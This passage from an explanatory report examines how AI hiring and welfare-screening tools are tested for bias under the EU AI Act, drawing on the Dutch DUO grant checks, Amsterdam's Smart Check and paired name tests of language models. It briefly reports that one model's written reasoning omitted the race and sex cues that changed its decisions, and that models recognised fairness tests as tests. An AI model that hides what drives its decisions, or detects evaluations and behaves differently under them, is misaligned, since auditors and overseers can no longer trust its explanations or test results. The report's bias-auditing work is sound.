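| Labelled majority | 850 | 365 | 42.9% |

The true gap is 18 percentage points, but the provider measures 4.9 and could report that the tool is within a 5-point tolerance. The measured gap shrinks because two-thirds of the people labelled minority belong to the majority. In general:

measured gap = true gap × (share of minority labels that are right + share of majority labels that are right − 1)

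Here the measured gap is 18 × (0.333 + 0.941 − 1) = 4.9. A provider that knows both shares can calculate the true gap from the measured one. But it needs some people's real ethnicity to learn those shares, and the correction makes the margin of error more than three times as wide.

Wrong labels can also create a gap. Suppose the tool selects 40% of both groups, and the software labels people by postcode. The software again finds 50 of the minority applicants, of whom the tool selects 20. The 100 majority applicants it mislabels are mostly students in a mixed neighbourhood, and the tool selects only 10 of them because they lack experience. The selection rate for people labelled minority is then 30 out of 150, or 20%, compared with 43.5% for everyone else. The provider would report a large ethnic gap that does not exist, and could waste effort correcting it. The formula does not work here because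 the labelling mistakes are related to the tool's decisions.

### Linking to a statistics office

National statistics offices hold better data on protected characteristics. An office can match a list of decisions to its own records in a secure environment and return only totals for each group, so no one outside the office learns any individual's background.

The totals are less exact than the records because Statistics Netherlands rounds groups to the nearest ten and withholds results for groups smaller than ten. If a tool selected 13 of 16 minority women, rounding would change this to 10 of 20, or 50% instead of 81%. The office's categories also may not match ethnicity. Under the Dutch definition, people have a non-European migration background if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe, which usually excludes immigrants' grandchildren. A start-up that sells a CV tool in ten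 countries would need the cooperation of ten statistical offices.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. Article 4a mentions them alongside anonymised data, but van Bekkum notes that they are anonymous only if nobody can link them to real people. He adds that producing them requires a representative sample of real sensitive data. A provider may therefore need to rely on Article 4a to create the synthetic data that it has to consider using first.

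A synthetic data set has no more information about the real applicants than the sample it was generated from, however many records it contains. For example, the 95% interval for the 16 minority women was 57% to 93%. If the provider generates 1,600 artificial women with the same selection rate, the usual formula gives an interval of 79% to 83%. That precision is false, because the provider still has data on only 16 real women. If the sample lacked a kind of CV that is common in a minority, the artificial records will probably lack it too. Synthetic data are useful for developing a test, but they are weak evidence of how a tool treats real groups.

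### The Dutch student-grant checks

The Dutch education agency DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk score to decide whose address to check. Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a letter from the education ministry to parliament in November 2024, describes four steps:

1. A program gave every student with the grant a score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home.
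2. DUO staff went through the list and chose students for a home visit.
3. An outside firm visited the address or questioned neighbours.
4. DUO decided whether the student was entitled to the grant. If not, it demanded the money back and could impose a fine.

Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents got higher risk scores on a scale from 0 to 180, and DUO treated 60 or more as high risk. The three criteria did not include ethnicity, and DUO did not record students' migration background. The program scored more than 350,000 students over the years.

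In June 2023 journalists reported that the checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background. The minister stopped the risk-based selection at once, and DUO began choosing students for checks at random. The first inquiries had no data on individual students' backgrounds. The accounting firm PwC, for example, found it plausible that DUO had checked people in neighbourhoods with many migrants more often than the risk profile justified. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* describes this early work as based on surnames and estimates.

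Algorithm Audit then did a second study, using totals by country of birth and origin from Statistics Netherlands. The program had classed students with a non-European migration background as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and DUO's staff had picked the first group for home visits six times as often as the second. The minister concluded that the bias seemed stronger than PwC's work had suggested, though the two studies used different methods. Manual selection made the disparity much larger, so an audit of the program alone would have missed most of it.

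Totals were enough to test the program because its score depended only on education, age and distance. Holstege and colleagues count 160 possible combinations, and students with the same combination received the same score, so the auditors only needed to know how many students in each combination had a non-European background. If a CV tool used thousands of details, almost every applicant would have a different combination, and the statistics office would have to link the individual decisions itself.

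Holstege and colleagues also tested whether they could have found the problem without any data on origin. Their software repeatedly splits people into clusters to isolate those whom a system treats differently. Applied to 214,599 students from 2014, it produced three clusters, and the auditors then used the official totals to estimate the share of students with a non-European background in each:

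| Cluster | Students | Classed as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly vocational students, living closer to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| Mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University students only | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

The clustering software found the group that DUO treated worst, but it used the same three characteristics as the score, so its result largely reproduced the scoring rules. Only the official statistics showed the connection with migration background. Clustering can help an auditor decide where to look when no group data exist, but it cannot replace such data.

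The auditors compared selection rates, not error rates, because DUO knew whether there had been misuse only for the 3,179 students whose cases its staff had reviewed. The important evidence on whether the criteria were justified came from random checks in 2014 and 2017, which showed that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough. Distance had some predictive value, but only in certain ranges and only for students in higher education. The ministry concluded that the selection had no objective justification.

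The Dutch data protection authority agreed in a report published on 11 November 2024, which found a breach of the GDPR, according to DataGuidance's *AP finds DUO use of algorithms in education discriminatory*. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reports that the authority considered the processing of students' data unlawful because the criteria indirectly discriminated without objective justification. DUO had also failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024).

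The government apologised in March 2024. That October, a court in Overijssel annulled DUO's decision against one student, excluding the evidence from a home visit because the discriminatory selection had made it unlawful. The minister then decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand resulting from the selection process between 2012 and June 2023. About 10,000 students were to benefit, at a cost of €47 million plus €14 million for administration. The Ministerie van OCW acknowledged that students who had deliberately abused the grant would also get their money back, since DUO had no lawful evidence against them.

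The minister did not rule out future risk-based checks, but promised to test new criteria for correlation with migration background. In June 2026, a state commission on discrimination went further and advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services, citing DUO as an example (Advalvas, *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude*, 2026).

Article 4a may not help an agency with a similar system today, because it applies only to AI systems and models. The education minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that DUO's program followed fixed rules and did not use AI. Van Bekkum thinks the Act's definition of an AI system excludes most traditional rule-based software, although some may qualify depending on the context. An agency that scores people with a simple points table may therefore still have to turn to its national statistics office.

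## Methods of testing before launch

Providers without data on ethnicity or disability can still do part of the testing. They can examine how a data set was created, and they can give a hiring system pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. To compare results between groups of real applicants, they need to know which group each applicant belongs to. Each method supports a different claim, and a tool can do well on one test while another reveals serious bias.

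### Examining the data set

The tester starts with the system's training data. Suppose the CV-screening tool was trained on 20,000 old applications to three employers, with each application labelled "qualified" or "unqualified". The tester counts the applicants in each group, compares each group's share with its expected share of future applicants, and looks for gaps, such as a lack of applicants over sixty. The tester also finds out why the employers kept the applications, who labelled them, what instructions the labellers had, and how often two labellers agreed about the same CV.

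Article 10, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, covers most of these points, including the origin of the data, the labelling, and assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". These assumptions are easy to overlook. For example, if the label "qualified" only means that a recruiter once invited the person to an interview, the tool learns to imitate recruiters, including their prejudices.

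*Algorithmic bias risk management* (Bogdanov, Etti and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method, written for Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, in which organisations record basic facts in a workbook before they assess bias. These include who is affected, what data the system takes in, and whether staff make their own decision or just confirm the system's recommendation. Buscemi and colleagues would class such a workbook as a "control", which checks documents and procedures, rather than a test, which measures how the system behaves.

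Counting the people from each group in the training data is the easiest part of the examination, but it can miss the more damaging problem of biased labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments that changed some positive labels to negative in the training records of a disadvantaged group. The resulting models missed many more qualified people from that group, and the effect was considerably larger than that of having too few members of the group in the data. Even when the label bias was weak, leaving the group out of the training data was better than including it. A provider that responds to a shortage of women by adding thousands of badly labelled CVs from women may therefore make its tool worse.

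A good examination of the training data supports a claim such as "the data include enough women over fifty, and two assessors labelled every CV by the same written criteria", but it cannot show what the finished tool does with those data. If the tool is built on another company's language model, the provider usually cannot examine most of the text that the model was trained on.

### Comparing groups on held-out data

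To measure how the finished tool performs, the provider sets some applicants aside before training. All applications from the same person must stay on the same side of the split, or the tool may do well because it was trained on that person's other applications. The provider then fixes the version of the tool and the cut-off score, runs the tool on the held-out CVs, and counts the people selected and rejected in each group. A test of this kind produced the eight counts for the 600 men and 400 women.

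With a random split, the held-out applicants applied to the same employers as the applicants in the training data. A provider that wants to know how the tool will work for a new customer can instead hold out all the applications to one employer.

For the CV tool, the comparison would support only the claim that the true positive rates of men and women differ by no more than 7 percentage points for these applicants, these labels and this cut-off. That claim depends entirely on the labels being right. The comparison does not explain the cause of any gap, and it can miss a disadvantage within a group, as with the women who had taken maternity leave.

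### When the labels are biased

In the CV test, 160 of the 400 women had the label "qualified", and the tool selected 80% of them, the same share as for men. Now suppose that 200 women were in fact qualified and the assessors underrated 40 of them. If the tool treats those 40 like the other women labelled unqualified, the results are as follows:

| Women in the test | Number | Selected |
|---|---|---|
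| Qualified and labelled qualified | 160 | 128 |
| Qualified but labelled unqualified | 40 | 4 |
| Unqualified and labelled unqualified | 200 | 20 |

The tool selects 132 of the 200 qualified women, or 66%. If the men's labels are correct, the true gap is 14 percentage points, but the test shows no gap. A larger test would give a more precise estimate but would not correct this error.

If the labels for one group are wrong, the measured gap between groups can shrink while the true gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately corrupted the image labels for one group. When they increased the corruption from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the gap measured against the correct labels rose from 5.5 to 17.0. A provider that adjusted its system to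 close the measured gap could have widened the true one.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known case, commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of one large academic hospital. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the reasoning that sicker patients cost more. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

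The software was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, how doctors treat Black patients, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. Because the software predicted spending correctly, it underestimated Black patients' needs. In a simulation that removed the difference in health at the cut-off, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

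The researchers then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

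New York's financial services and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which owns Optum, the software's maker. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes their demand that the company show the software was not discriminatory or stop using it. They objected specifically to the software's reliance on past spending, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

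The usual checks would not have caught the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that conventional validation would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. Under the AI Act, a provider that declared calibration on cost as its metric would likewise have passed its own test, but an authority could still ask under Article 10 why the provider assumed that cost represented need.

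To detect biased labels, a tester needs a second measure of what the label is supposed to represent, such as the diagnoses and laboratory results that Obermeyer and colleagues had. For the CV tool, new assessors could judge a sample of the rejected applicants without seeing names or the old labels, or applicants could complete a short work task. Software can help compare possible labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, which its developers tried on 1,024 patients from the health-cost data to find the least biased outcome to predict. Such software still requires someone to have recorded a better outcome. Supervisors' ratings may not be better, because supervisors can have the same prejudices as recruiters.

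### Why removing sex or ethnicity proves little

Providers sometimes offer as evidence that their system does not use a protected characteristic. The health-cost software did not use race either. In a 2020 article reprinted by Stoyanovich and Wood in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus write that most of the remaining data are biased too, so a developer must either remove nearly everything or keep biased data.

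Language models can pick up group membership from ordinary text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine models in which demographic identity was still detectable in the prose of CVs after identifying details were removed. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymous CVs, naming the alumni network of either a historically Black university or a mostly white one. When the prompt described the employer, the models they tested favoured applicants linked to the historically Black universities.

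Removing other inputs can sometimes help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of software that predicts crime from arrest records. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences, but is also more likely to be arrested again. If location has little effect on crime itself, including it improves the prediction of arrests and worsens the prediction of crime. A test against arrest records would then favour the model that is worse at predicting crime. Whether to drop an input therefore depends on how the labels came about, which the tester can learn only from outside the data set.

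### Paired tests

A paired test gives the system the same application twice, changing only a signal of group membership, usually the name. Economists developed the method by sending matched fictitious applications to real employers. It suits tools built on language models because they read free text, with no field for sex that a tester could inspect, and because their answers depend on the wording of the prompt as well as on the CV. The provider also does not need to know anyone's real ethnicity, because it assigns the signal itself.

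For the CV tool, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Take the 1,000 test CVs and remove names, pronouns and other signs of sex.
2. Make two copies of each, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, drawing from a long list so that no single name decides the result.
3. Run both copies through the complete tool, with the real prompt and job advertisement.
4. Count the pairs in which the tool selects one copy and rejects the other.

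Suppose the tool selects only the man's copy in 25 pairs and only the woman's copy in 15. The other 960 pairs show no difference. The gap is (25 − 15)/1,000, or 1 percentage point, and its standard error is:

√(25 + 15 − (25 − 15)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0063

The 90% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 2 points, well within a 5-point tolerance. The comparison of qualified men and women, which used the same CVs, had a margin of error of ±6.4 points. The paired test is more precise because the two copies of each CV have identical qualifications, so differences between applicants cannot add error to the result.

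A paired test shows only whether changing the name changes the decision. If the tool penalises career breaks, it does so under both names, and the test finds no difference, even though the penalty affects more women than men. A paired test can therefore support a claim that the tool does not react to the tested signals, but it is poor evidence against indirect discrimination, for which the provider still needs the comparison of real groups.

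Kusner and Loftus add that few aspects of a person's identity are as easy to change as a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination. Testing for disability bias, for example, requires changing something other than the name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 ranked a CV lower when disability-related awards were added.

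### What paired tests of language models have found

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models whether to invite fictitious applicants to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of short profiles for entry-level American jobs. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, invited only the applicant with a typically white name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. This is similar to the gap field experiments found among human employers. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Most favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and most also favoured women, by up to 5.8. A provider that tests only for disadvantage to women or minorities could miss these gaps.

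Karvonen and Marks showed how much the result of a bias test depends on the prompt. They gave commercial and open models real CVs with different names and an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in favour of Black and female applicants. The gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11.

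The effect was hard to predict. Asking three commercial models to write out their reasoning removed the gap in one setting, but adding the demand for the top 10% brought it back. The bias persisted when Karvonen and Marks deleted all language about diversity from the company description. Claude 4 Sonnet's decisions on 63 CVs changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. A provider therefore cannot rely on the tool's own explanations as evidence of fairness, or on a test that uses a simpler prompt than its customers will.

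Test results also depend on the task. Keita and colleagues turned 2,484 CVs into twelve versions each and had five older models estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short assessment. Every model gave the male versions higher average salaries, by about 1% to 3%, even though most newer models in Gao and colleagues' study favoured women for interviews. But the versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When Keita and colleagues used the same descriptions for both sexes on 300 CVs, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. A test that changes several signals at once is more realistic, but it cannot show which of them affect the tool's output.

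If a language model only summarises CVs for a recruiter or another program, the tester has to examine the summaries too. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million summaries from four models. The facts stayed largely the same when the candidate's name changed, but the evaluative language varied slightly, mostly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions less stable without consistently harming one group, so a comparison of average selection rates could miss the effect.

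The most recent models show much smaller gaps, at least in simple tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, accepted or ranked job applicants, loan applicants and emergency care patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. Equivalence tests also ruled out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the biggest penalty an earlier study found in charitable aid decisions. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was about as large as any group difference they measured, or larger.

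This is encouraging for providers, but it does not show that their tools are fair. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, and the older models in Karvonen and Marks' study also looked fair with short prompts. The models also detected obvious tests. They always gave four identical applications under different names the same rank, and when asked what the request was for, they usually answered that it was a fairness or bias test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore made the comparison less obvious by mixing applications of different quality, which they balanced across groups.

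Their study also shows how a flaw in test design can mislead. In one part, a change of wording seemed to produce a large disadvantage of 0.32 points for Black names, but the groups had received different applications. When each group received the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01. To check that their method could detect bias, they added artificial gaps to the results. The method recovered a large gap almost exactly but could not reliably detect the smallest ones. A provider can do the same by deducting points from one group's scores and checking that the test detects the deduction.

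All four studies that measured decisions or salaries used American names or groups. A European provider needs names that signal the groups in its own markets, and should check that the model recognises the signal. In Keita and colleagues' check, models identified the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. If the model does not recognise a group, finding no gap is weak evidence of how the tool treats members of that group whose CVs make their background clearer.

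### Correcting the system before launch

A provider that finds a gap can change the data, the model or the way it turns scores into decisions. If the labels are wrong, relabelling is the most direct remedy, as the health-cost case showed. For a language model, the easiest remedy is an instruction not to discriminate, but this failed when Karvonen and Marks tested it with realistic prompts. They had more success when they located the patterns associated with race and sex in the models' internal calculations and set them to a neutral midpoint. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, while the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a provider that rents a commercial model normally doesn't have.

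Reweighting changes how much each training record counts. A common formula is:

weight = share of the group × share of the label ÷ actual share of that combination

Suppose the training data have the same mix as the CV test, in which 40% of applicants are women, 46% of all applicants are qualified, and 16% are qualified women. Each qualified woman then gets a weight of 0.40 × 0.46/0.16, or 1.15, and each qualified man 0.92. In the weighted data, 46% of each sex are qualified, so the tool is less likely to treat sex, or a proxy for it, as a sign of ability. The formula uses the existing labels, so it does not correct them for women whom the assessors underrated.

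Test results from before retraining no longer describe the tool, so the provider has to repeat the tests on applicants whose data it did not use to choose the correction. If it tries ten versions and keeps the one with the smallest gap on the test set, that gap is probably small partly by luck. Equal results on the metric that the correction was designed to equalise are weak evidence of fairness by themselves, so the provider must also show that accuracy is still adequate and that the correction did not move the errors elsewhere, for example from women in general to older women.

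Separate thresholds leave the scores unchanged and use a different cut-off for each group. If the tool selects men with at least 60 points and women with at least 55, a woman with 57 gets an interview and a man with 57 does not. Supporters can argue that this treats equally qualified people alike if the score underrates women by five points. But the tool then decides by the applicant's sex, which is direct discrimination and may exceed the limits on positive action set in *Kalanke*. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers set different premiums for men and women on the basis of statistics, which suggests that an accurate group average may not justify treating individuals differently by sex. Reweighting carries less legal risk because the finished tool applies one rule to everyone, though courts have not yet settled whether it is lawful.

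Separate thresholds by ethnicity or disability would also require the tool to use data on each applicant's group in every decision. Article 4a probably does not cover such permanent use, because it requires the data to be deleted.

A provider that uses separate thresholds for men and women would also have to explain why its system fails a paired test. Two CVs that score 57 points and differ only in the applicant's name would get different results, as the provider intended. The provider would need evidence that the score underrates women, such as a blind reassessment of applicants near the cut-off, and a legal basis for treating the two applicants differently.

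## Whether test results hold where the system is used

A provider tests its system on one set of people with one cut-off. Its customers then use the system on other people, often with a different cut-off, and their staff decide how far to trust the output. Any of these can produce a gap between groups that did not exist in the provider's test, however careful that test was.

### Different applicants

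In the CV test, 50% of the men and 40% of the women were qualified. Suppose an employer also receives applications from 600 men and 400 women, but only 20% of the women are qualified after it advertised widely to attract women from other professions. The tool still selects 80% of qualified and 10% of unqualified applicants in both groups.

| | Men | Women in the provider's test | Women at the employer |
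|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 300 of 600 | 160 of 400 | 80 of 400 |
| Qualified and selected | 240 | 128 | 64 |
| Unqualified and selected | 30 | 24 | 32 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 38% | 24% |
| Precision | 88.9% | 84.2% | 66.7% |

The gap in selection rates grows from 7 to 21 percentage points, and the ratio falls from 0.84 to 0.53. The provider can still truthfully say that the tool gives qualified men and women the same chance, but a rejected woman now has much stronger figures to show a court. A third of the women the tool selects are now unqualified.

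The provider could have calculated this before launch. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) simulates a different mix of groups by weighting each test record by its group's expected share among future users divided by that group's share in the test. The same method works for qualifications. To simulate this employer, each qualified woman in the test gets a weight of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, and each unqualified woman gets 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. The 128 qualified and 24 unqualified women selected in the test then count as 64 and 32, as in the table. A provider could publish such figures for several plausible kinds of customer.

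Nobody knows in advance what share of the women applying to a new employer will be qualified. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026), which studies how fairness carries over when such shares change, assumes that developers have correct answers for their old data but not for the new place, where answers are expensive to collect or arrive late. An employer may learn after a year whether the people it hired do the job well, but it usually learns nothing about those it rejected.

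Reweighting also assumes that qualified women who apply to the employer resemble those in the test. Women from other professions may use job titles that the tool has rarely seen, so it may overlook more of them. The old test cannot show this because it contains no such CVs.

### Different cut-offs and input data

An employer with few vacancies will raise the cut-off. Suppose the provider tested the tool with a cut-off of 60 points, where it selects 240 of the 300 qualified men and 128 of the 160 qualified women, a true positive rate of 80% for both. At 80 points it selects 90 of these men and 24 of these women. The rates are then 30% and 15%, so a qualified woman is half as likely to be selected as a qualified man. This can happen if the tool deducts a few points for career breaks, which leaves many women above the lower cut-off but below the higher one. A provider can address this by reporting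 results for every cut-off that customers can choose, or by restricting the choice in its instructions.

Employers also control what goes into the system. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits recruitment at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers through the commercial platform TalentClue. Agency staff turn each vacancy into filters and keywords, the platform returns matching profiles, and staff choose a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between 2017 and 2022.

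Overall results for men and women did not differ significantly. For jobs with mid-range salaries, however, the agency shortlisted women at 79% of the men's rate. The data contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. A bias test of the platform would also miss them, because it can only compare people who reach the platform.

Galdón-Clavell could not trace the gaps to a particular step. The agency had kept no record of its keywords or of the profiles the platform left out, and TalentClue had not disclosed its matching method or any fairness tests, even to the agency. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications, so some of the gaps may have a legitimate explanation.

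### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Smart Check was Amsterdam's model for selecting welfare applications for investigation. The city tested it for bias, corrected it and tested it again, but it failed in use. The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals.

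Ordinarily, a caseworker in Amsterdam reviews each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the joint investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the initial screening from caseworkers. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

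The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators. The designers chose a type of model whose scores are relatively easy to explain. They left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that these represented ordinary applicants poorly, because more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that the labels depended partly on subjective judgement.

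The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. The council's criticism led the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It considered the algorithm disproportionate given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. *Citizen panel*, a page on the city's research site openresearch.amsterdam, mentions the council's "valuable input" but not its call to end the experiment.

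### Bias in the first model and its correction

For its first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
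| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the false positive share (second row) because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged for investigation. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. On the measure in the last row, Dutch applicants did worse than non-Dutch applicants.

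The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants' records that were worth investigating and more weight to those that were not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Wrongful flags then affected both groups almost equally. The city did not try to correct other differences. The model still wrongly flagged more men than women, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

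In internal tests, the corrected model also seemed to work better than the caseworkers, improving accuracy by 20%. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It promised that an employee would check every flagged application before a full investigation, and that staff would be trained not to rely too heavily on the model. The city had also assessed the model's effects on data protection and human rights.

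### The live pilot

The pilot ran in 2023, from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications. The city had built it to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city's model passed its tests after some adjustment and then failed in the real world. The bias had returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. The journalists also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city had not examined.

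The model flagged too many applicants because more than half of the cases in its training data were suspicious, so it overestimated how common such cases were among ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off would probably have solved this. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

A change in the share of suspicious applications could have distorted the city's chosen measure, but in the opposite direction from the change observed. If only 7% of each group had been worth investigating and the first model's error rates had stayed the same, it would have wrongly flagged 24% of all Dutch applicants and 41% of all non-Dutch applicants. This would have raised the ratio from 1.3 to 1.7, to the disadvantage of the non-Dutch. The 2023 applicants may have differed from the 2021 applicants in other ways, or the new weights may have overcorrected.

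Some of the gap may also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more. The 95% interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so the data would not rule out equal treatment. The same 22% would be stronger evidence if both groups had more wrongful flags. Either way, the city could no longer claim that the model was fair.

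The journalists' accounts differ on how the city compared the model with caseworkers during the pilot. According to the joint investigation, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' description of its methods, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so no direct comparison was possible. Both accounts may refer to the employee who checked the flagged applications. That check can show how often the model's flags were wrong, but not which applicants a caseworker would have selected.

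A better pilot would assign applications at random to the model or to a caseworker, so that the comparison is fair. It would also investigate a small random sample of unflagged applications to find out whom the model and the caseworkers each miss. The drawback is that some people would face an investigation without any grounds for suspicion.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council that he had decided to stop Smart Check. The project team had wanted another year or so to refine the model. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

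### Did the tests work?

On a favourable reading, the city acted as a responsible developer should. It found the first bias before anyone was harmed, limited the pilot to a few months and ended the project when the results were bad. It also published enough for journalists to reconstruct the failure, which few owners of failed systems do.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, draws the opposite lesson. He told the journalists that Amsterdam had used every tool of responsible AI on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". Before the pilot, he had warned that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness for combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background. The bias test, expert reviews and impact assessments had not stopped the city from using the model on real applicants.

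These readings concern different tests. Results from the test before the pilot were reassuring about the corrected model, but they did not hold, and the decision was based on the pilot. The Amsterdam case is therefore good evidence for live trials with a real possibility of stopping, but it gives little support to the idea that a provider can establish fairness beforehand. Under the AI Act, however, a provider may sell a hiring tool based on pre-launch tests alone. A provider also has more reason than a city council to continue after a disappointing trial, because it has customers and investors to satisfy.

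Article 60 of the Act allows providers of Annex III systems to test them in real-world conditions before launch. Providers need a plan approved by the market surveillance authority and, normally, the informed consent of participants. People who consent may differ from those who don't, as with volunteers who state their ethnicity.

After Amsterdam stopped using the algorithm for welfare checks, it went back to caseworkers, whose selection was biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated but still opposed the algorithm. She and other advocates saw low benefits and the city's distrust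 of recipients as the larger problems.

### Whether people correct biased advice

The Act relies on people to catch problems that tests miss. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the deployer's staff can oversee them, disregard their output and stop them.

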